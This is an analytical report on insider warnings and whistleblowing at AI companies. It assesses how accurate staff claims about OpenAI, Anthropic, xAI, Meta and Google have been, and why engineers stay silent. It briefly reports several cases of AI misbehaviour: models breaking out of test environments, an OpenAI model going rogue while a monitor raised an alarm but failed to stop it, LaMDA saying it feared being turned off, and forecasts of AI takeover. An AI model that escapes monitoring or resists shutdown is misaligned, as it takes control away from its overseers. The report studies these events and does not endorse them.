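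AIWI took its facts from public sources, mainly news reports, and, as with the named cases, did not contact the companies. It asked the whistleblowers to review and endorse its case studies, so where they replied, only one side of the dispute had checked the text. AIWI also writes that anonymous disclosures in a single year outnumbered its named cases from almost a decade, but the comparison means little because AIWI decided how many of each to publish.

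In most of the sixteen cases, private concerns became public mainly through the press. Officials may have received some of the same information earlier in unpublished confidential reports, but otherwise they learned it from the news.

### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its flagship models from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people who knew the testing process, including someone testing the o3 model. According to AIWI's summary, they also said that OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models and not the versions it released. In a previous six-month round of testing, testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

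These observations could be checked against OpenAI's records, which would show when each round of testing started and which version the testers had. OpenAI told the newspaper that automation had made its tests faster and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The company thus confirmed that the timetable was shorter but did not accept that the tests were worse.

OpenAI has a reasonable point, because software can finish a set of questions in an afternoon that used to take people weeks. But automated tests check for dangers somebody has already thought of. If testers needed two months to find a capability, that was probably because nobody knew to look for it sooner, and automation doesn't obviously help with that.

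AIWI adds that METR, the outside testing group, corroborated the report. METR knew how long its own staff had with a model, which is useful evidence, but it would not normally know how long OpenAI's staff had.

AIWI says the story prompted "congressional scrutiny" but doesn't name an inquiry, and no authority appears to have acted on it. California did not pass SB 53 until that September.

### Sexual images at xAI

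Annotators, who read and label conversations to help train a chatbot, are among the people who know most about what users ask it for. In September 2025 more than thirty current and former xAI workers told Business Insider they had seen users ask the company's chatbot, Grok, for sexual images or stories about children. In some cases Grok had produced the material. One worker quit because there was so much of it.

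xAI made no reports in 2024 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, in a year when other companies made 67,000 AI-related reports. The centre can easily confirm that number. But it covers the year before the workers spoke, and US law requires a company to report abuse material it knows about without requiring it to search for any. So the zero could mean that xAI ignored what it found, or that it found nothing because it wasn't looking.

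The Washington Post followed on 2 February 2026 with accounts from more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and of X, the social network xAI had bought. The former employees, who also disclosed internal documents, said that safety teams had repeatedly warned management that people could use the company's AI tools to make sexual images of children. They also said that the safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025. An investigator could check both claims against the company's emails and payroll.

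AIWI does not report any reply from xAI to either story. Elon Musk, who runs the company, had said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok.

The Post's article is unlikely to have caused the French police raid on xAI's offices, although the raid came within days of it and AIWI lists it among the story's results. AIWI also credits the earlier Business Insider report with triggering a criminal investigation in France. That report may not have triggered it either, because in December 2025 Grok was at the centre of a scandal over sexualised deepfakes and posted many of them on X, where the police could see them. Malaysia also opened a criminal investigation, and regulators in Britain and Australia took action.

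The former employees could still tell investigators that management had received warnings, which the images could not show. That can matter a great deal when a court decides whether a company was careless or knew what it was doing.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published details of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of about 200 pages. According to AIWI, the source was an anonymous employee. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversation. They also permitted racist hypotheticals, and false medical information if it came with a disclaimer. Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved the rules.

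Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it. It told Reuters that the examples were wrong and inconsistent with its policies. That is hard to reconcile with the approvals, since rules that a legal department has approved are normally company policy. The document could not show how often chatbots had talked to children in this way, but anyone could judge the rule without trusting the employee who leaked it.

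Forty-four state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, the Senate opened an investigation, the FTC began an inquiry, and Meta overhauled its policies on chatbots for teenagers. The leak very probably caused the official response, because people outside Meta could not otherwise have read the rules, and the company did not dispute them. Attorneys general could also use existing consumer protection and child safety laws. By contrast, the people who described OpenAI's shorter tests reported something that was probably legal.

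### Three departures early in 2026

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026. The reasons for such departures differed a lot, though news coverage tended to treat them as one story.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president responsible for product policy, in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic text. OpenAI had accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called absolutely false. The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. AIWI calls the case the "adult-mode firing", which assumes that her objections were the reason, though no court appears to have examined the question. It would help to know whether the complaint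 came before or after she objected to the product, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against other managers.

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises that went well beyond AI. The warning was so broad that an official who read it would have found little to investigate.

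Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a guest essay in The New York Times. *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026) cites the essay as an example of how public such exits had become. Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already announced publicly, and thought the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes. She argued that people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses and their marriages, and that a company paid by advertisers will be tempted to exploit this. Researchers can test her forecast in a few years by checking whether OpenAI has kept its promise that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

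### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI in 2024 had reached about six million.

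Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Coxon as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the danger but felt they had to beat their rivals because they believed none would be as responsible as they were.

These are judgements, as is Coxon's forecast that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He also made one claim about what he had seen and heard. In a post reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people who choose careful words for the press express fear in private. He named none of them. This is a report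 of what his colleagues believe, which they could confirm or deny, though many readers took it as a prediction of extinction.

*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told Axios he had been at Anthropic for roughly four months and had left two months before his equity would have vested. Some critics say he was there for six weeks. He worked on making models more capable, so he was better placed to describe the pace of the work than the quality of the safety tests. Sceptics pointed out that The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, which suggests that he had planned the publicity. Most people with something to announce do the same, and it has no bearing on whether he was right.

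### What Hubinger and Marks confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct about what staff believe. He gave his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

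*'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) mistakenly gives Hubinger's figure as under 10%. It also reports a follow-up post in which he pointed to Anthropic's risk report, which rates the danger from current models as very low; his estimate is about systems that do not exist yet.

Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate runs until 2036. Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% that a typical researcher gave AI Impacts in 2022 for the risk of losing control of AI. But that survey question had no time limit. Someone who puts the risk above 10% within ten years is considerably more worried than someone who puts it at 10% over all time.

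No one can check Hubinger's percentage, and it is best read as a measure of how worried he is. His remark about the missing plan is more useful to officials because he is responsible for the work, the remark reflects badly on his employer, and officials could ask Anthropic to show what plans it does have.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. An anonymous staff survey that recorded seniority could test the second claim, but no company seems to have published one. Marks wrote that companies continue developing the technology because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also wrote that researchers can nudge models towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them.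 As evidence, he cited models that had broken out of test environments that summer, which the companies had already disclosed.

Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, joined Marks in calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. All three worked at Anthropic, Coxon for the shortest time. Coxon's claim that OpenAI's staff don't understand the stakes has much less support. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that "extreme caution" was needed, and two members of its safety staff wrote that companies should slow down. Those replies suggest that some people at OpenAI take the danger as seriously as Coxon does.

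### How the companies answered

Anthropic told CNN that it had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and that it builds models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards. OpenAI declined to comment to several news outlets. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than any it had released.

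Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than his press office. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In an essay that came out a day earlier, he had argued for pacing AI development, but wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon thought governments might need to ban capability improvements temporarily. So the two men agree about the danger but disagree about whether Anthropic should keep building more capable models while it looks for a solution.

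Coxon explained the disagreement in a question-and-answer session on X a week after he resigned. According to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese report based on one in Business Insider, he said that Anthropic's leaders had largely provoked the latest race, towards AI that builds its own successors, because they thought it was inevitable. He also thought they distrusted the Chinese and American governments too much to believe negotiation could work. Amodei answers that if Anthropic moves too slowly, the wrong people will end up in control of the technology.

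Each position depends on a guess about what rivals would do. If OpenAI and others would have pushed towards self-improving AI at the same speed without Anthropic, its participation does little harm and may do some good. If they sped up because Anthropic did, its leaders helped create the race they feared. As evidence that they did, Coxon says OpenAI dropped side projects such as Sora, its video generator, to keep up. That would fit his account, but companies also drop products that lose money.

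A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", Constantin reports. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had failed to say what people were supposed to do. Coxon had proposed a temporary ban, but governments would have to impose it, so the proposal offers little to a worried reader.

### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

On 3 October, days after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had worked at the company for three and a half years. He helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve major model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). That role put him in a good position to know whether the reports left anything out.

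Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the systems become more powerful. He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) adds that he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during tests.

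The most specific details appear in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an excitedly worded Chinese summary of the essay. According to this summary, OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face break-in, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and a person stopped the training run two and a half hours later. OpenAI's logs would show the times of the alarm and the shutdown. The delay could matter legally under SB 53 if OpenAI had promised a faster response in its framework.

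Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with hands-on experience keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing reactor meltdowns. OpenAI is a large company, so he may just not have met such employees, but it could answer him by naming a few. His claim that the culture is broken is a judgement that these details support but don't prove.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Days earlier, the company had confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which is good evidence for this claim. But Robinson was mainly worried about accidents during training or testing, which cancelling a launch does not prevent.

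Joshua Achiam, who had by then left OpenAI after almost nine years, said that Robinson's central criticism was right. He thought that safety practices that were good enough a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Achiam is a useful witness because he does not automatically support people who go public. In 2024 he opposed the Right to Warn letter's demand that companies tolerate leaks as a last resort. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said that aviation learned its safety lessons from terrible accidents over many decades, and that AI is moving too fast to do the same.

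By contrast, a prominent commentator known as roon called iterative deployment a huge success. That is a fair description of ChatGPT's early years, because most of its mistakes were small enough to correct. Robinson's argument is about whether the next mistakes will also be small enough to correct.

### What Congress did

Two senators reacted to Coxon's posts, according to paddo. Ted Cruz called them "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to pause AI development, but he had started before Coxon resigned. No hearing on Coxon's or Robinson's account appears to have followed.

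Coxon gave legislators few details to examine. He identified no broken rule in his posts, and a committee that called him as a witness would mostly have heard his opinion of two companies' priorities. Robinson could have given the committee more details, including about the failed shutdown.

### Leave or stay?

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, a researcher who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Coxon had already said he was leaving the industry altogether.

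Chat GPT Is Eating the World suggests that Coxon might have done more good by staying at Anthropic, unless the company was ignoring him completely. A public resignation attracts attention, but it is unclear what else it achieves. Hubinger, who is at least as worried as most of the people who left, has stayed and still said publicly that Anthropic has no plan. Nothing suggests that the company punished him for it. But Anthropic's chief executive had largely agreed with Coxon, so Hubinger's experience may be a poor guide for someone at a less sympathetic company.

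Anthropic's history gives another reason for doubt about leaving. ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recalls that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and set up the company in 2021. They presented it as the more safety-minded alternative, but by 2026 the two companies were competing fiercely to build the most advanced models. People who leave for a safer rival may just add another competitor, which is an argument for leaving the way Coxon did.

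Leaving also affects what outsiders can learn. Robinson can describe how OpenAI handled an alarm in the summer of 2026, but he will not see how it handles the next one. A regulator that depends on reports from staff needs people inside who notice when a test is too short and care enough to report it. If those are the people who follow Bengio's advice, fewer staff will be there to see the next shortened test. His advice has a better chance of working if many people act on it together. A company that lost most of its safety staff in a month would struggle to launch a model responsibly and would have to explain why, whereas one that loses them a few at a time can hire replacements.

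## How accurate have insiders' warnings been?

A regulator that relies on reports from staff needs to know how often the reports are true. One way to find out is to grade individual claims. A claim is "confirmed" if documents or the company itself bear it out, and "supported" if several people with first-hand knowledge give the same account but no public record settles it. It is "contested" if the company or another witness denies it and outsiders can't tell who is right, and "not yet testable" if it is about the future.

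| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit papers threatened vested equity (2024) | Confirmed | Vox obtained the papers, and OpenAI dropped the terms |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India (2024) | Confirmed | Microsoft admitted it after first denying it |
| Meta's rules let chatbots talk romantically with children (2025) | Confirmed | Meta said the document was genuine |
| xAI's safety teams warned managers about sexual images of children (2026) | Supported | More than half a dozen former employees gave accounts |
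| Some OpenAI staff wanted to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge user (2026) | Supported | Company sources described it; OpenAI confirms only that it considered a report |
| OpenAI's faster safety tests were worse tests (2025) | Contested | People who knew the testing process and the company disagree |
| OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner because of his security memo (2024) | Contested | OpenAI denies it |
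| AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036 (Evan Hubinger, 2026) | Not yet testable | It is a forecast |

The three confirmed claims concern a contract, a product test and a rulebook, all of which leave a record. The contested claims concern a motive and the quality of some work, which a company can dispute even while admitting every underlying fact. The table includes only well-known cases, and a complaint discredited within a week would probably never have become well known, so three out of eight isn't a success rate. Grades also change, and the claim about Microsoft was still contested when Platformer wrote about the Right to Warn letter in June 2024.

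### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-known false alarm came from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), Google had assigned him to question LaMDA to find out whether it showed prejudice, for instance against certain religions.

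Lemoine's main evidence was what LaMDA wrote. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that he transcribed nine conversations between the model and Google researchers and submitted an argument based on them. One transcript included statements that LaMDA was a person, had rights and feared being turned off. Lemoine took his findings to Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of responsible innovation, but neither agreed with him (BigDATAwire, 2022). He also hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist, and told a member of the House Judiciary Committee that Google was treating it unethically. Google put him on leave on 6 June for breaching confidentiality and had fired him by the end of July.

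Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's claim that the company's chatbot was sentient, and had found nothing to support it and "lots of evidence against it". He added that it made no sense to attribute human qualities to current chatbots (BusinessTech, *Google suspends engineer who claimed AI bot had become sentient*, 2022). Google had an obvious interest in saying so, but independent experts overwhelmingly agreed. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

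Lemoine had access that outsiders lacked, and LaMDA probably produced something close to the text he reported, although Mind Matters' *When LaMDA "Talked" to a Google Engineer, Turns Out It Had Help* (2022) argued that someone had edited it. His mistake was to infer from the text that LaMDA had feelings. LaMDA was trained on human writing, in which people often describe their fears and ask for respect. A model trained this way can produce similar sentences when a conversation leads towards them, whether or not it feels anything.

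Suppose a sentient LaMDA would plead not to be turned off in 90% of such conversations, and a LaMDA without feelings would produce the same words just as often. Reading the plea multiplies the odds that LaMDA is sentient by the ratio of those two rates, which is 1, so it should not change anyone's opinion. Reading nine such transcripts should not change it either.

More conversations with LaMDA would not have settled whether it was sentient, because scientists have no agreed test for sentience. Agüera y Arcas had also talked to LaMDA, and had just written in The Economist that he "felt the ground shift under my feet", according to *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. He still rejected Lemoine's claim. The transcripts were excellent evidence for the job Google had given Lemoine, because anyone reading them could see whether the chatbot had insulted a religion.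 Prater (2022), in *Google's AI chatbot*, notes that many other people have since become convinced that chatbots are conscious. Most of them presumably never worked at an AI company, so the impression seems to come from talking to chatbots rather than from inside knowledge.

### Dated forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo has published two unusually detailed forecasts. "What 2026 Looks Like", from August 2021, described the coming years one by one. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly more capable than people during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance was 50%, were somewhat later.

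In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the first forecast with him. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from his organisation, the AI Futures Project, checked the second forecast, AI 2027, against events. The organisation's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) did so again in August.

| Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021: by 2025, AI agents browse the web and work for long periods | Right | Collier |
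| 2021: the US and China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | It began in 2022 | Collier |
| 2021: the chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse | Collier |
| 2021: by 2026, AI propaganda and censorship split the internet along political lines | Largely wrong | Collier |
| 2025: a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | The best was 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
| 2025: the leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion by late 2025 | About $20 billion | AI Futures Project |
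| 2025: the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October | AI Futures Project |
| 2025: China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast is impressive, but he wrote it about a year before OpenAI hired him, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out, so it shows what a careful outsider could work out from public information. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like so far* (2025) graded 35 of the forecast's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 completely right, nine partly right and seven wrong, going by its yearly counts (its totals row lists eight partly right and six wrong). Accuracy fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024. The exact score means little, because the grader spent about an hour on the task, relied mostly on intuition, and counted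 "the hype is building" as one prediction. The grader's impression that technical predictions did better than those about society is more useful.

AI Futures Project first estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so something the scenario put a year away was taking about 18 months. In August 2026 it raised the estimate to 70–90%. The group was assessing its own forecast, though its headline figure came from whichever of two methods made the forecast look less accurate. These averages also combine very different things, such as a company's valuation and how much AI speeds up research. The research speed-up matters far more because it drives the rest of the scenario, and a critic at Second Thoughts noted that, by the group's own estimate, it was only 17% of what the group had predicted.

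FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) gives a more detached view. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed to the original AI 2027 timeline forecast but found the scenario far-fetched. A year later, it thought many of the details were "scarily close" to reality, including a model that became a skilled hacker as a side effect of learning to code. But it moved its own forecast for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

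Kokotajlo has often revised his forecast of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which defines it as AI at the level of top experts, lists his median as about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 that November and 2027 by December 2022. He had joined OpenAI in 2022, but ChatGPT had also just come out, so it's hard to say whether anything he saw at work changed his estimate. By January 2026 his median had moved later, to December 2030.

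In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts changed more after METR estimated, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admitted that even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by October 2026. They now think AI will probably replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

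A forecast that moves about three years in each direction within two years is best read as a wide range. But the latest surprise shows that a forecaster known for alarming predictions can be too cautious.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, which predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, has a more mixed record so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its eight major predictions to be on track. It judged one, that open-source models would fade, to be clearly wrong and left the other four undecided. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei and a few other people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected artificial general intelligence to exist already. Forecasters like Kokotajlo get interviews because they forecast well, so their records can't show how accurate insiders are on average.

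### Why a good record on capabilities is not enough

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some with proven forecasting records and others with expertise in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, to estimate long-term risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked their answers to 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so choosing the best short-term forecasters would not have shown whether the more worried or less worried participants were right.

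A catastrophe requires several things besides a capable system. Suppose two researchers both think there is an 80% chance that AI will outperform people at research by 2030. One thinks there is a 20% chance that such a system would try to escape human control and a 30% chance that people would then fail to stop it, which makes the overall risk about 5%. The other puts those chances at 60% and 70%, which makes the overall risk about 34%. Even if their shared forecast about capabilities proves right, it won't show which estimate of the risk is more accurate.

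The remaining steps depend heavily on how companies and governments behave, which was the least accurate part of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. Capability forecasters can also check their predictions every few months, when a new model comes out, but nobody can practice predicting human extinction that way. When Collier asked how much his record should make her trust him in general, Kokotajlo answered "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", which seems about right.

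Some catastrophe forecasts have dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. A year without a takeover would be some evidence against his forecast but would not refute it, because he was describing a possibility.

### Reasons to discount insiders, and reasons not to

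People who fear AI may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, used to discount short timelines for roughly this reason. In 2021 his median forecast was 2060, but unexpectedly fast progress helped bring it down to the early 2030s. Selection can't explain all of the worry, because researchers in the AI Impacts surveys who had barely thought about the subject were about as worried as the rest. But it makes the share of worried people on a safety team a poor guide to the danger. Selection matters much less for observations, since a tester's anxiety doesn't change the number of tasks in the log.

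Another suspicion is that warnings are advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could attract investors. This is a fair reason to be careful with statements from executives and from employees who hold equity. But most of the claims in the table make the companies look careless rather than powerful, and Kokotajlo risked his equity by refusing to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but Lemoine was apparently sincere too, so sincerity doesn't establish that a warning is accurate.

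Former employees may also have grudges or new interests. Aschenbrenner publicly criticised OpenAI's security only after the company fired him, and Kokotajlo now runs an organisation that would attract less attention if people stopped worrying about AI. Some leave for competitors, as Anthropic's founders did. The best check is whether someone without the same motive agrees. Jacob Coxon's account of what Anthropic's staff believe passed this check, because Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed it while still working there. Aschenbrenner's account of why OpenAI fired him has had no such support. Companies have motives too, and Microsoft's denial in the case of the Indian tests was false.

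The most serious problem is that each employee sees only a small part of a company, and people can misjudge even their own part. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic employees estimated on average that AI made their coding about four times faster. A METR study of developers had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of two times. METR (2026) also concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because such answers are hard to calibrate. If engineers can be wrong by a factor of two about their own work, officials should be cautious when an engineer describes the safety culture of a whole company.

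Other pressures make insiders say less than they know. Most people who left OpenAI before May 2024 gave up the right to criticise it so they could keep their equity. Loyalty has a similar effect on people who stay. Coxon said senior colleagues expressed fears in private that they softened for the press. Confidentiality restricts even people who want to talk. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel to his 2021 forecast, but he was limited in what he could say publicly about the future while he worked at OpenAI, and the sequel came out only after he left.

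Outside experts with special access face the same limits. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR could disclose the removal, which an ordinary employee usually can't do.

These pressures don't cancel out the biases towards alarm, because they affect different kinds of claims. Worry mostly leads employees to overstate forecasts, which they can usually publish without revealing a secret. Pay and confidentiality mostly keep them from disclosing test results, dates and names. The public therefore probably hears too many predictions from insiders and too few facts. An official who responds by discounting everything insiders say will also discount those facts, which are easier to check than the predictions.

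## Why do engineers who see a risk often not raise it, or raise it without effect?

Researchers who interview engineers generally find that engineers notice problems and care about them. Many keep quiet because they expect speaking up to hurt them or achieve nothing, and those who do speak often lack the authority to change anything. Confidentiality agreements can stop engineers from telling a newspaper about a danger, but don't explain why they wouldn't tell their own managers.

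The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports on Alessia Vlasceanu's interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers easily named problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that are hard to explain. Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. Vlasceanu and her colleagues call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency", and blame box-ticking, deadlines and rewards for speed.

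Engineers have some reason to give this account, because telling a researcher that the company got in the way is more comfortable than admitting they didn't care enough. The Manchester team plans a larger survey, but it will presumably also rely on what engineers say about themselves. Company records of who raised which risks, and when, would be better evidence.

### Who took part in the studies

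Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Many others refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample probably lacks the people under the tightest restrictions.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited through Twitter, message boards and a developer meetup, and asked whether people had ever had ethical concerns about their work, so those who had never had any would have had little reason to reply.

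In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what gives people on AI teams a "license to critique", meaning the sense that criticism is acceptable. They asked 16 people in four teams to play a card game about what could go wrong with AI products, then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game differed from discussions at work.

Few if any of these people worked on frontier models. Ali and colleagues withheld the names of the companies, which had about 6,000 employees or more. They could include Google and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which were far smaller at the time. The 2023 survey covered non-profits, contractors and companies outside the technology industry. The teams that played the game came from a media streaming company, a multinational developing AI hardware for factories, and a group of activists. The Manchester announcement doesn't name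 any employers.

The concerns were different too. Most were about unfairness, privacy, advertising or military uses, and hardly anyone worried about a model escaping human control. These studies are therefore a good guide to what can keep an engineer quiet, but they can't show how often this happens at a frontier developer.

### Fear of retaliation

Speaking up can lead to retaliation. Of the 30 whistleblowers whose cases Beri and Baker collected from other industries, at least 17 suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and the evidence was unclear for three more. Four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of at least 13 and helped those of at least five. Half of the 30 first reported internally, but at least 25 eventually told someone outside.

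These figures almost certainly overstate the risk of retaliation for an ordinary complaint. Beri and Baker chose their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. Retaliation helps make a case notable. Suppose 1,000 employees complain, managers handle 950 of the complaints privately, and the other 50 employees go public. If 30 of those 50 employees and 20 of the other 950 suffer retaliation, the rate is 60% among the public cases but 5% overall.

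The claim that whistleblowers report internally before going outside is more believable because Beri and Baker cite an earlier study that found the same pattern without relying on famous cases. A journalist describes a similar pattern in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. He says whistleblowers usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, and almost all of those he has worked with then tried an official channel before approaching the press.

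An engineer deciding whether to speak up doesn't know the true rate of retaliation either. She has mostly heard about the famous cases, which are the worst ones. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as evidence of the risk they were taking. One public dismissal can therefore frighten staff even at companies that have never punished anyone for speaking up.

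Most of the penalties people fear are milder than dismissal. A woman who played the card game had heard that she was "too negative at work", and was saving her disagreements for the subjects she felt most strongly about. Another player said it was hard to object in large meetings where the chat filled with praise for a new product. Research on offices in general fits these accounts. For a 2003 study of silence among employees, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 people, and 85% had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason they gave was fear of being seen as negative or as troublemakers.

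A manager's presence doesn't always silence people. Members of one team that played the game with their manager said they could speak freely in front of her, but they had worked together on formal ethics reviews, where their job was to criticize.

Some employees also have much more to lose than others. An engineer told Widder and colleagues that Indians on H-1B visas, which tie the right to stay in the US to a job, often have to find new work very quickly or leave the country. After another engineer raised a concern in the aid sector, a director told him that the sector was small and his career in it was "pretty much over". Frontier AI is also a small field, so a researcher who annoys one developer may worry about what its managers will tell the other four or five.

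### Doubt that anyone will act

People are more willing to risk speaking up if they think it will achieve something. In the 17 cases where Beri and Baker could tell whether the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act, 12 had doubted it. All 12 reported anyway, so the figure can't show how many of their colleagues stayed silent because of the same doubt.

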